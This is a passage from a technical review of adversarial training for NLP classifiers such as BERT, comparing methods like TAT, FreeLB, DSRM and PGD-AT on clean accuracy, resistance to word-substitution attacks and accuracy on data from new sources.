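The largest gains came on data from other sources. Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it, with no further training, on four other natural language inference datasets. These included SNLI, where the first sentence of each pair comes from a photo caption, SciTail, which draws on science questions, and MedNLI, which draws on patients' clinical notes.

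| Test set | Ordinary training | FreeLB | Virtual adversarial training | TAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 55.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| MedNLI | 43.2 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| SciTail | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| SNLI | 80.1 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |

TAT raised accuracy by 10.4 points on HANS and 17.4 on MedNLI, but by only 0.9 on SNLI. Virtual adversarial training achieved about two-thirds of the HANS gain and 86% of the MedNLI gain. TAT's 2.5-point lead over virtual adversarial training on MedNLI amounts to about 35 of the 1,400 test pairs.

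The HANS gain also depends on an unusually low baseline. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (*Mind the Trade-off*, 2020) fine-tuned the same kind of model on MNLI five times and got an average of 61.1% on HANS. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019) got 62.4%. Against those baselines, TAT's 65.8% is a gain of three to five points. FreeLB and virtual adversarial training gain almost nothing against them.

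HANS scores vary a great deal from run to run. One of the six HANS categories contains pairs in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on that category ranged from 6% to 54% across the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues trained, which is enough by itself to move the overall score by eight points. With only one run of each method, TAT's 3.3-point lead over virtual adversarial training could therefore be luck.

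It is also unclear why the tally would help on HANS, which has only two answers, entailment and non-entailment. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, so confusing them doesn't lower the score, and BERT typically fails by answering "entailment" too readily. But when BERT mislabels a contradiction on MNLI, it usually answers "neutral", so TAT mostly pushes these pairs towards "neutral", which would also count as correct on HANS. It pushes them towards "entailment" less often than if it chose between the two wrong labels with equal probability. TAT may still help by making the model's output smoother in general, but virtual adversarial training does that too.

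Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a large model pretrained on many languages, on English and tested it on the 15 languages of XNLI. Average accuracy was 80.9% without TAT and 81.7% with it. The gain was 1.6 points for Thai, 1.5 for Hindi and 1.3 for Urdu, compared with 0.2 for English and none for German. The team notes that TAT helped most with the languages least like English, but Swahili, another distant language, gained only 0.2 points.

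The XNLI comparison leaves out FreeLB and virtual adversarial training but includes the random-noise methods R3F and R4F, which scored 81.2% and 81.4%. Random noise without an adversarial search therefore gained up to 0.5 points, compared with TAT's 0.8. TAT leads R4F by about 15 of the 5,000 test pairs in each language.

### Different objectives and a very small bound

TAT is no longer a strictly zero-sum game, because its search maximises the probability of the target label, whereas its update penalises any change in output. The best perturbation for the search can therefore incur a smaller penalty than another perturbation would. Suppose the model gives the entailment pair from above its probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is "neutral". One perturbation changes them to 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of 0.038. Another changes them to 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25,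 with a penalty of 0.077. The search selects the first because it raises "neutral", although the second changes the output more.

Robey and colleagues also gave the adversary and the model different objectives, but they did so to get a guarantee that TAT lacks. If the best perturbation towards each wrong label still leaves the right label ahead, no perturbation within the bound can cause an error. TAT tries only one wrong label, so it can miss an error towards another. On MNLI, trying both wrong labels would only double the number of searches. The closest evidence on whether this would improve clean accuracy comes from images. Robey and colleagues compared the best checkpoints from ten-step training on CIFAR-10. The version that searches towards every wrong label had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 83.7% for the standard version. Under a ten-step attack, its accuracy was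 45.7%, compared with 46.7% for the standard version.

TAT limits any adversary to very small perturbations. Each entry can be at most 0.00001, so even if all 768 numbers for each of 256 tokens changed by that much, the whole perturbation would have a length of 0.0044. In *DSRM*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained FreeLB on film reviews with limits on this length of up to 1.0. Resistance to three word-substitution attacks rose markedly as they raised the limit, except for a slight drop against one attack above 0.6. Perturbations more than a hundred times shorter may still improve clean accuracy, but there is little reason to expect them to protect a model from word substitutions, and Pereira and colleagues did not test TAT against such attacks.

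Because the bound is so small, dropout might also account for much of the penalty, as with R3F. TAT switches off 10% of units during training, or 20% on MNLI. If dropout accounts for most of the penalty, that would explain why the source of the tally made so little difference.

### Concentrating on examples instead of labels

TAT gives every example the same weight, but training can also target a model's weaknesses by giving some examples more weight and leaving the inputs unchanged. Clark and colleagues did this with a simple classifier that uses only the word overlap between the two sentences, the shortcut that HANS tests for. They weighted each MNLI pair by one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so a pair with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.2% on HANS and fell from 84.2% to 83.5% on MNLI.

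Utama and colleagues used a similar classifier to reweight examples and reached 65.3% on HANS, up from 61.1%, with no loss on MNLI. Their full method keeps every example but trains the model to be less confident on those that can be solved with the shortcut, and it reached 69.1%. These results roughly match or exceed TAT's 65.8% on HANS, but both groups had to know the shortcut in advance, and TAT doesn't require this knowledge.

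DSRM, short for distribution shift risk minimisation, reweights examples without such knowledge. It treats an attack as a change in how often different inputs occur and trains the model against a damaging change of that kind. Gao and colleagues implement this in each round as follows:

1. Give every example in the training batch a weight of 1.
2. Update a copy of the model on the batch.
3. Measure the copy's loss on held-out examples, and compute how that loss would change if each weight rose a little.
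4. Raise the weights that would increase the held-out loss, and lower the others.
5. Update the real model on the same batch with the new weights.

For a plain gradient step of size τ, the slope in step 3 is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{held-out}}}{\partial w_i}=-\tau\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{held-out}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where wᵢ is the weight of example i, ℓᵢ is its loss and θ′ are the copy's parameters after the update. The slope is positive when the two gradients point in conflicting directions, meaning that learning from this example makes the model worse on the held-out ones. If the slopes for two examples are 0.3 and −0.1, a step of size 1 changes their weights to 1.3 and 0.9. Gao and colleagues describe the effect as more attention to examples with a high loss. By this formula, an example gains weight when it conflicts with the held-out data, which may also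 be true of a mislabelled one.

DSRM's theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to its algorithm, so the evidence for the method is experimental. If an adversary moves every input by at most ε, the distribution of inputs also moves by at most ε in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the data has to travel. The worst loss over all distributions within that distance is therefore an upper bound on the loss under attack, and reducing it would lower that bound. But the algorithm only reweights existing examples. If the model had zero loss on every training example, no reweighting would raise the loss, even if a small perturbation of each input caused an error.

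That evidence is strong on resistance to attack. The team fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks, averaged the results over three seeds, and attacked the models with three word-substitution programs. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, one of those programs. FreeLB++ is a version of FreeLB with a longer search.

| Dataset | Ordinary | FreeLB | FreeLB++ | DSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
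| SST-2, short film reviews | 93.1 / 5.7 | 93.6 / 8.5 | 92.9 / 14.3 | 91.5 / 32.8 |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 90.6 / 5.8 | 90.7 / 12.8 | 91.1 / 16.4 | 90.1 / 27.6 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 92.1 / 10.3 | 93.2 / 35.0 | 93.2 / 45.3 | 93.4 / 56.3 |
| AG News, news topics | 93.9 / 28.6 | 94.7 / 34.8 | 94.9 / 51.5 | 93.5 / 62.9 |

DSRM also had the highest accuracy under the other two programs, except against BERT-Attack on QNLI, where FreeLB scored one point higher. One pass over SST-2 took 607 seconds with DSRM, compared with 227 for ordinary fine-tuning, 911 for FreeLB and 2,278 for FreeLB++.

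No experiment compares TAT and DSRM directly, but both papers report clean accuracy on short film reviews and QNLI. TAT improved on ordinary training by 0.7 and 1.1 points on the development sets, while DSRM lost 1.6 and 0.5 points on its test data. The size of DSRM's drop depends on how far it may shift the weights. As Gao and colleagues raised this limit to about 0.2, clean accuracy and resistance both improved. Above that, resistance kept improving but clean accuracy fell, and they recommend settings between 0.8 and 1.5.

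## Does the same training give both accuracy and resistance to attack?

With standard settings, the same training usually does not give both accuracy and resistance to attack. Training with tiny perturbations of the embeddings tends to raise a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text but gives it little protection against word substitutions. Training on substituted words protects it better but lowers its accuracy somewhat. But some models trained with much larger embedding perturbations improved on both measures, and one trained on reworded reviews became far harder to attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

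### Seven variants of one model

Altinisik and colleagues provide the most useful side-by-side comparison. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on MR, a set of short film reviews, in the ordinary way and in seven other ways:

- Two variants add altered copies of the reviews before training starts. BackTranslation translates each review into another language and back, and SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps.
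- Three substitute words during training, using the attack programs A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack.
- Two perturb the embeddings. PGD-AT adds the true-label loss at the perturbed input to the ordinary loss, and LDS is a form of adversarial regularisation.

The team then ran four word-substitution attacks on every model. In the table, attack success is averaged over the four attacks, and the Yelp column gives the accuracy of the MR models on Yelp reviews.

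| Training | MR accuracy | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27 | 87.06 | 93.49 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| SSMBA | 85.24 | 87.72 | 93.49 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| BackTranslation | 84.96 | 87.77 | 93.44 | 56.5 | 41.6 |
| A2T | 83.58 | 83.62 | 92.59 | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 83.90 | 81.79 | 92.70 | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.61 | 80.41 | 92.63 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
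| LDS | 86.49 | 81.80 | 93.24 | 61.5 | 71.4 |
| PGD-AT | 86.59 | 88.16 | 93.80 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

PGD-AT had the best clean accuracy on both MR and IMDB. Its gain amounts to about 14 more correct sentences out of 1,066 in the usual MR test set, and about 80 more correct reviews out of 25,000 on IMDB. But on IMDB, attacks succeeded slightly more often against PGD-AT than against ordinary BERT. A2T-MLM, the most resistant of the word-level variants on IMDB, cut the attack success rate to 49.2%. It lost 0.8 points of accuracy on IMDB and 1.4 on MR, and training it on IMDB took almost ten times as long as training PGD-AT.

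The averages for PGD-AT hide large effects in opposite directions. On IMDB, it reduced the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0%, a slightly better result than A2T-MLM's, but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T uses the gradient of the loss to choose which word to replace, and training that flattens the loss around each embedding may make this gradient less useful. TextFooler instead deletes words one at a time and measures how the output changes, so flatter gradients would not hinder it in the same way.

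Altinisik and colleagues conclude that word-level training gives the best resistance, which they attribute to training on the same kind of change that the attacker makes. Their figures only partly support this. On MR, the A2T attack succeeded 27.6% of the time against the model trained with A2T and 20.9% against PGD-AT. On IMDB, BackTranslation resisted the attacks better than any word-level variant and lost only 0.05 points of accuracy. The team suggests that long reviews let translation produce more varied rewordings, which would explain why BackTranslation had no such lead on MR.

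The odd result is LDS's drop of more than five points on Yelp after training on MR. After training on IMDB, LDS scored 92.09% on Yelp, compared with 91.24% for ordinary training. The team blames noisy labels for LDS's poor resistance to attack, because many reviews are neither wholly positive nor wholly negative. But the LDS penalty doesn't use the label, so noisy labels should hurt PGD-AT at least as much. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, and the drop on Yelp may be partly due to an unlucky run.

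Altinisik and colleagues also examined individual neurons to try to explain why embedding perturbations help accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, found the five neurons most closely associated with each part of speech, and listed the words that activated those neurons most. Across the eight tags they report, 33 of 71 listed words had the matching tag after ordinary training and 48 of 73 after PGD-AT. They take this as a sign that the model learned the task instead of memorising examples. The evidence is thin, because the match for past-tense verbs fell from five out of five to none, and a simple classifier using only the ten top-ranked neurons scored almost the same with PGD-AT (35.3%) as with ordinary training (34.2%).

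### Why a ball around a word misses its synonyms

An attacker who replaces "good" with "decent" moves the input from one word's embedding to another's, which can be far away. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbation to a length of 0.003. Spread evenly over the several hundred numbers in a single token's embedding, this changes each number by about 0.0001. A model can therefore give the same answer at every point within 0.003 of "good" and still give a different answer at "decent".

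A larger bound can include words with the opposite meaning. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (0, 0), "decent" at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.9, −0.1) and "bad" at (−0.3, 0.8). A ball of radius 0.5 around "good" contains neither synonym. Reaching "decent" takes a radius of 1.02, and that ball also contains "bad", which is 0.85 away. The model would then have to call the review positive even if "bad" replaced "good". Real embeddings can have this layout. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good".

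Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced the ball with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a word and all its synonyms. In the example, this is the thin triangle between "good", "decent" and "fine". Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the words' embeddings:

$$\hat v=\sum_j w_j\,v(s_j),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

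where the sⱼ are the word and its synonyms, v(sⱼ) are their embeddings and wⱼ are the weights. The inner step searches for the most damaging weights. A penalty favours putting nearly all the weight on one word, which keeps the result close to text that someone could type.

The shape of the region greatly affected accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, on IMDB and attacked it with a program that evolves substitutions over many rounds. Accuracy under attack was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% when the region was a ball and 79.0% when it was the convex hull.

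This result depends on knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, gave the attacker and the defender different synonym lists. BERT trained with the convex hull had 28.2% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, compared with 39.0% when the defender had the attacker's list. Two other defences built on synonym lists also lost about 15 points when the lists differed.

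Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, also call access to the attacker's list unrealistic. Their method trains without one by penalising an upper bound on how sharply the model's output can change with each number in its input. But they still define the attack as replacing words with close neighbours in the embedding space, as does *S-GBT* (2026).

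A similar problem arises when researchers try to prove that a classifier is robust. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, used software to check whether a classifier gives the same answer at every point in a region around a sentence's embedding. Small balls around the embedding were easier to verify, but hardly any points in them correspond to real sentences. Regions built around rewordings of a sentence were easier to verify than balls and covered more unseen rewordings. Adversarial training inside those regions generally worked better than training inside balls.

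### When the label no longer fits

Word-level training avoids embedding points that match no text, but its substitutions can change a sentence's meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020) gives the example of TextFooler replacing "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised". Altinisik and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of their word-level variants to labels that become wrong when the meaning changes.

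Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured how often this happens by asking 378 people to judge reviews from IMDB, MR and Yelp, some altered by one of nine attack programs. People gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The rate was 85.9% for TextFooler, 71.1% for BERT-Attack, 63.5% for PSO and 55.4% for BAE, which is close to guessing. TextFooler, PSO and BAE are three of the four attacks in the comparison of seven variants. Some of the texts counted as successes for these attacks are therefore ones that people would also label differently, so the success rates overstate how easily the models go wrong.

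Other estimates vary widely. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that the labels of original and altered MR sentences agreed 92% of the time. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. Its test is much stricter because it counts a change of meaning as a failure even when the label stays the same, as when "superb" becomes "decent" in a review, and it requires every substitution in a text to be acceptable. People accepted only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, so if substitutions are independent, a text with three of them passes about 1.4% of the time (0.24³). Only the label matters for training a sentiment classifier, so the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the better guide to how many label errors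 to expect in the training data.

However, training on imperfect substitutions doesn't always reduce accuracy. Hauser and colleagues replaced important words in each training batch with random near-synonyms, without searching for the most damaging ones, and kept the original texts in the batch. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, while clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.25 points. But the replacements came from the same word vectors that TextFooler uses, so protection could be weaker against an attacker that gets its synonyms elsewhere.

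### What happens with a looser bound

Li and colleagues judged embedding perturbations much more favourably. They compared eleven defences for BERT, and their own FreeLB++ was the most effective against TextFooler. It removes FreeLB's bound ε and searches for longer, with 30 inner steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.1% to 51.5% and clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Both also rose on IMDB.

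They then varied the bound on AG News. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler. PGD is the standard loop.

| Bound ε | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 / 21.8 | 95.4 / 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 / 43.6 | 95.5 / 36.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 / 45.2 | 94.9 / 45.8 |

Removing the bound altogether gave the same results as a bound of 1, because a few steps of fixed length never got that far.

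The limit on perturbation size explains much of the disagreement with Altinisik and colleagues. They used a limit of 0.003, which is below the smallest in the table, and even at that smallest limit PGD training improved on ordinary BERT by less than three points under TextFooler. The DSRM experiments support this explanation, since FreeLB resisted attacks better as its limit rose.

But a small bound can't explain why PGD-AT made TextFooler more successful on IMDB. In tests by Li and colleagues, PGD training with its original bound reduced TextFooler's success on IMDB from 88.8% to 72.3%. Limits on the attacker may explain this difference. Li and colleagues allowed at most 50 candidates for each word, let the attacker change no more than 10% of the words in an IMDB review, and capped its queries to the model. Altinisik and colleagues describe no such limits.

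Adversarial training can slow an attack without preventing it. TextFooler needed an average of 1,026 queries per IMDB review against FreeLB++, compared with 488 against ordinary BERT. If an attack has to change more words to succeed, a cap on changes will make some attacks fail. Without a cap, the attacker can keep replacing words, though the text may drift further from its original meaning. Testing small and large bounds under both sets of attack rules would show how much each difference contributes.

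The results also depend on which attacks are tested. Li and colleagues left PSO out of their main tests because it was slow and did poorly with a limited number of queries. PSO was one of the attacks that PGD-AT did worst against, with PSO's success rate on IMDB rising from 46.4% to 66.2%. Even among the attacks they kept, FreeLB++ did not always improve on the original FreeLB. On AG News, its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 41.8%, compared with 43.9% for FreeLB.

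A milder trade-off remained even without the bound. FreeLB++ was most accurate on clean text with five inner steps, but most resistant to attack with about 30. Li and colleagues suggest that a long search produces inputs too unlike the original text, and that learning from them harms the model.

### Resistance that disappears under a better attack

A model can appear resistant because it gives the attacker no useful feedback. Most word-substitution programs try a replacement and check whether the model's confidence falls. If a replacement lowers the confidence from 98.2% to 95.3%, the program keeps it and looks for another. Multiplying the model's internal scores by 100 would leave its answers unchanged, but both confidence figures would round to 100%, and the program could not detect that the replacement had helped.

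*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows that training can produce this effect by accident. The experiments used MR and DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Rescaling the gradients to a fixed length during training made the models extremely confident and raised a PGD-trained model's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.9% to 58.0%. When the attacker first adjusted the model's confidence to a realistic range, accuracy fell to 17.7%, close to an ordinary model's 17.8%.

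Under TextFooler attack, PGD and FreeLB without the rescaling scored only about two points higher than ordinary training, and their clean accuracy was slightly lower. This is closer to the results of Altinisik and colleagues than to those of Li and colleagues. The tests did not include FreeLB++, so its larger gains still need this check.

One gain remained after the adjustment. Dividing the model's scores by 200 during training forces the model to separate its scores for different labels more widely. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

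### Memorised attacks

Robust overfitting, a decline in resistance to attack on new data as training continues, also affects language models. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT on short film reviews with FreeLB and two related methods, using ten inner steps. The loss on perturbed training sentences fell almost to zero within a few passes over the data, while the loss on perturbed test sentences kept rising throughout training.

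To check for memorisation, they attacked the training sentences again from new random starts. Models trained with FreeLB still classified nearly all of them correctly, but accuracy dropped sharply, even on the training sentences, when the search took more than the ten steps used in training. The models had apparently learned to handle particular sentences under a particular strength of attack.

Stronger dropout and penalties on large weights did not solve the problem. A technique called flooding worked better. It replaces the training loss J with

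$$|J-b|+b$$

where b is a small target, here 0.1. A loss of 0.04 then counts as 0.16, so training pushes it back up towards 0.1 instead of down to zero. With flooding, the loss on perturbed test sentences no longer kept rising, and accuracy on them improved.

The benefit mostly did not carry over to word substitutions. Under TextFooler, ordinary BERT scored 7.0%, FreeLB 8.9% and FreeLB with flooding 11.9%. Adding flooding to TAVAT, which tailors the perturbation to each token, lowered its score from 14.6% to 11.2%. Memorisation is therefore only part of the problem, because a model can generalise to new sentences with perturbed embeddings and still fail when an attacker changes the words.

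### Learning to ignore one kind of distraction

Training on real text can be just as narrow. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) studied question answering on SQuAD with AddSent, an attack by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that adds a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. The sentence resembles the question but contains a wrong answer, such as Chicago where the right answer is Prague. The table shows F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer. "Varied" training data has distractors in random positions with a wide range of fake answers.

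| Test passages | Ordinary training | Trained on AddSent | Trained on varied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Distractor at the end | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| At the start, with new fake answers | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Training on AddSent almost doubled the score on AddSent, but much of that gain disappeared when the distractor was in a different position. The model had learned that the last sentence was unlikely to hold the answer. In a separate experiment, a model trained with distractors only at the start showed the reverse pattern, scoring 79.8 when the distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last.

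Varied distractors removed this shortcut but lowered the score on the original AddSent test by 2.6 points. All the tests still use question-like sentences with a fake answer, so they don't show that the model would withstand a different kind of attack.

The small loss on unaltered passages was also avoidable. Wang and Bansal gave the model two extra signals for each word, marking whether a synonym or an antonym of it appeared in the other text (the passage or the question). With ordinary training, these signals raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6. Combined with varied distractors, they raised it to 78.9, and the score on unaltered passages recovered to 84.5, almost the same as with ordinary training.

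## Do the accuracy gains carry over to data from another source?

Only some of the accuracy gains carry over. In the published comparisons, adversarial methods helped when models moved from Wikipedia to biomedical articles and from English to other languages. They made almost no difference to average accuracy across several sentiment or entailment datasets from new sources, and they reduced accuracy on a few individual datasets. Theory also predicts harm when the training data contain a misleading pattern that is harder for the adversary to disturb than the real one.

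### What smoothness can promise

Jiang and colleagues argue for smoothness on the grounds that a new sentence close to a training example tends to get a similar answer. This could also apply when the new sentence comes from another source.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They treat a new source as being within distance r of the old one if moving every example by at most r could turn one into the other. Suppose that perturbations of up to 2r change the loss on the training examples by at most κ on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the worst loss on any source within distance r differs from the training loss by at most

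$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/p)}{n}}$$

where M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of values in an input, D measures how widely the inputs are spread, and n is the number of training examples.

The theorem covers only nearby sources. Yi and colleagues point out that it is useless for distant ones, such as cartoons when the training data are photographs. Its bound is also too loose to guarantee anything for a typical text classifier. For a single embedding of 768 numbers, even if 2D/r² were only 1, the second term would exceed the largest possible loss unless there were more than about 1.6 million training examples. SST-2, the set of short film reviews in GLUE, has 67,000. A smaller r would require far more examples.

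The min-max objective does not guarantee gains on data from another source, because it covers only the training examples and perturbations of them no larger than ε. Two models can have the same worst-case loss and give opposite answers on all other inputs. The perturbations used in language work are often tiny, and no biomedical article is that close to a Wikipedia passage. Any gain on such an article is a side effect, perhaps of fitting fewer quirks of the training data, and we need experiments to find out whether it occurs.

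Yi and colleagues report that FreeLB-style training improved accuracy on shifted data for models fine-tuned on four text datasets. They also found that ordinary pretraining makes a language model less sensitive to perturbations, and that more text and more training steps strengthen this effect. A well-pretrained model may therefore benefit less from adversarial training.

### From Wikipedia to biomedicine, and from short reviews to long ones

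Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, compared adversarial and random perturbations on new sources. Their name for the general method refers to the "posterior", the model's output probabilities. The method extends virtual adversarial training to random perturbations and to two measures of difference besides the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the squared Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For small changes, all three reduce to

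$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_k\frac{(\Delta f_k)^2}{f_k}$$

where fₖ is the probability of label k, Δfₖ is its change, and c is a constant that depends on the measure. A change of 0.01 costs nine times as much for a label with a probability of 0.1 as for one with 0.9. Jacobian regularisation, an older method that penalises the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs, has no such weighting.

The team fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on BioASQ, whose questions are about biomedical articles. They also fine-tuned it on SST-2, which has short reviews by professional critics, and tested it on the longer amateur reviews in IMDB. They chose all settings using only held-out data from the training source. The question-answering columns show F1 scores and the others show accuracy.

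| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | BioASQ (new) | SST-2 | IMDB (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 57.1 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2 | 60.8 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Random, Kullback–Leibler | 77.6 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 88.7 |
| Random, Hellinger | 77.6 | 60.0 | 93.0 | 88.7 |
| Random, Jensen–Shannon | 77.5 | 58.3 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial, Kullback–Leibler | 78.9 | 60.1 | 93.1 | 86.7 |
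| Adversarial, Hellinger | 79.2 | 60.7 | 93.2 | 87.4 |
| Adversarial, Jensen–Shannon | 79.3 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.3 |

On BioASQ, the adversarial versions gained 3.8 points on average and the random ones 2.1. On IMDB, however, random noise gained 0.9 points and the adversarial versions lost 0.2. The standard form of virtual adversarial training raised accuracy on SST-2 by 0.8 points but lowered it on IMDB by 1.0, or about 250 reviews. Altinisik and colleagues found a much larger drop on Yelp, where adversarial regularisation on short film reviews lowered accuracy by more than five points.

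The BioASQ gain may come simply from abstaining less often rather than from smoothness. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a model trained on it learns to abstain, but every BioASQ question in this version has an answer in its passage. A model that abstains less would therefore score higher on BioASQ even if it understood biomedical text no better. This would fit the results for Jacobian regularisation, which lost 2.3 points on SQuAD 2.0 and gained 3.7 on BioASQ. Counting how often each model abstained would test the explanation.

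The differences between the three measures are also hard to interpret. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence under the approximation above, so training should be nearly the same if it is given four times the weight. The team tried weights of 1, 4 and 10 for each measure, yet the two adversarial versions scored 1.6 points apart on IMDB. Dropout may make the outputs differ too much for the approximation to hold, or the gap may be chance, since the paper gives only one score for each method.

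In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues removed half of the SST-2 labels and applied the penalty to the unlabelled reviews as well. The penalty made up for the missing labels on SST-2 but not on IMDB, whose reviews come from another source. The adversarial version with the Hellinger distance scored 92.4% on SST-2, matching the 92.3% from ordinary training with every label. On IMDB it scored 86.5%, compared with 87.7% for the fully labelled ordinary training.

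### Averages over many new sources

Results from one or two test sets can easily mislead. In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) used twelve. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and tested it on five other sentiment datasets, then fine-tuned it on MNLI and tested it on seven other entailment datasets. They ran each method with three seeds.

ROAST combines a one-step adversary with selective updates. It scores each parameter by the sum of its squared gradients, which indicates how much the parameter matters for the task. At each update, it changes a random selection of parameters, favouring those with high scores. This is meant to stop adversarial training from overwriting general knowledge from pretraining.

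ROAST's main results are average improvements of 18.39% on sentiment and 7.63% on entailment, but these averages are weak evidence of better accuracy on new sources. Each combines five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on new sources, accuracy on adversarial examples, calibration, and the ability to recognise inputs from unrelated datasets. The improvement on each measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that ROAST closes. On sentiment data from new sources, accuracy rose from 91.79% to 92.38%, closing 7% of that gap, the smallest of the five improvements. On entailment data from new sources, accuracy fell from 64.31% to 63.95%.

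| Training | Sentiment, familiar | Sentiment, new | Entailment, familiar | Entailment, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.29 | 91.79 | 89.97 | 64.31 |
| Standard adversarial | 96.48 | 91.75 | 90.24 | 64.23 |
| FreeLB | 96.33 | 91.94 | 90.27 | 64.94 |
| SMART | 96.86 | 91.49 | 90.74 | 63.27 |
| R3F (random noise) | 96.56 | 91.79 | 90.41 | 63.54 |
| Weight consolidation | 96.60 | 92.15 | 90.54 | 65.04 |
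| ROAST | 96.87 | 92.38 | 90.64 | 63.95 |

SMART had the highest accuracy of any method on familiar entailment data but was a point worse than ordinary training on new data. Weight consolidation uses no adversary and penalises movement away from the pretrained parameters. It improved on ordinary training in all four columns and had the highest accuracy on new entailment data.

Kim and colleagues also isolated the adversary's effect fairly well by running three fine-tuning methods with and without it: ordinary fine-tuning, weight consolidation, and a two-step method that trains the final classifier before the rest of the model. Across the three methods and two tasks, adding the adversary changed accuracy on new sources by −0.26 to +0.29 points, averaging +0.04. Most of these changes are smaller than the variation between seeds. For RoBERTa-large on these tasks, staying close to the pretrained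 model seems to matter more than the adversary.

An average can hide a large effect on one dataset. For example, Pereira and colleagues reported a 17-point gain on clinical notes, but that result came from a smaller model, BERT-base, and one test set.

### Another language

Adversarial training may suit a change of language better than a change of topic, even though a change of language looks like the larger shift. Multilingual models tend to give a word and its translation similar embeddings, so a translated sentence can resemble a perturbed version of the original. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) makes this comparison between adversarial examples and failures of transfer. It tests adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which trains on random perturbations, with models that learn a task in one language and are then tested on it in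 others. Both methods improved text classification, and the gain was larger when the two sentences in a pair were in different languages.

Pereira and colleagues found that targeted adversarial training raised average accuracy on XNLI by 0.8 points, which also suggests that the gains carry over. But random noise achieved more than half of that gain, and XNLI's sentences are translations, so they test only a change of language.

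### Does robustness to new sources come with robustness to attack?

If the two kinds of robustness had a common cause, methods that improve one should usually improve the other. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (*Generalized but not Robust?*, 2022) tested this with methods designed to improve accuracy on data from new sources. Most of these methods change the training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI for entailment and BERT on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, for question answering. "Altered inputs" in the table are test examples with changes such as swapped characters and replaced words.

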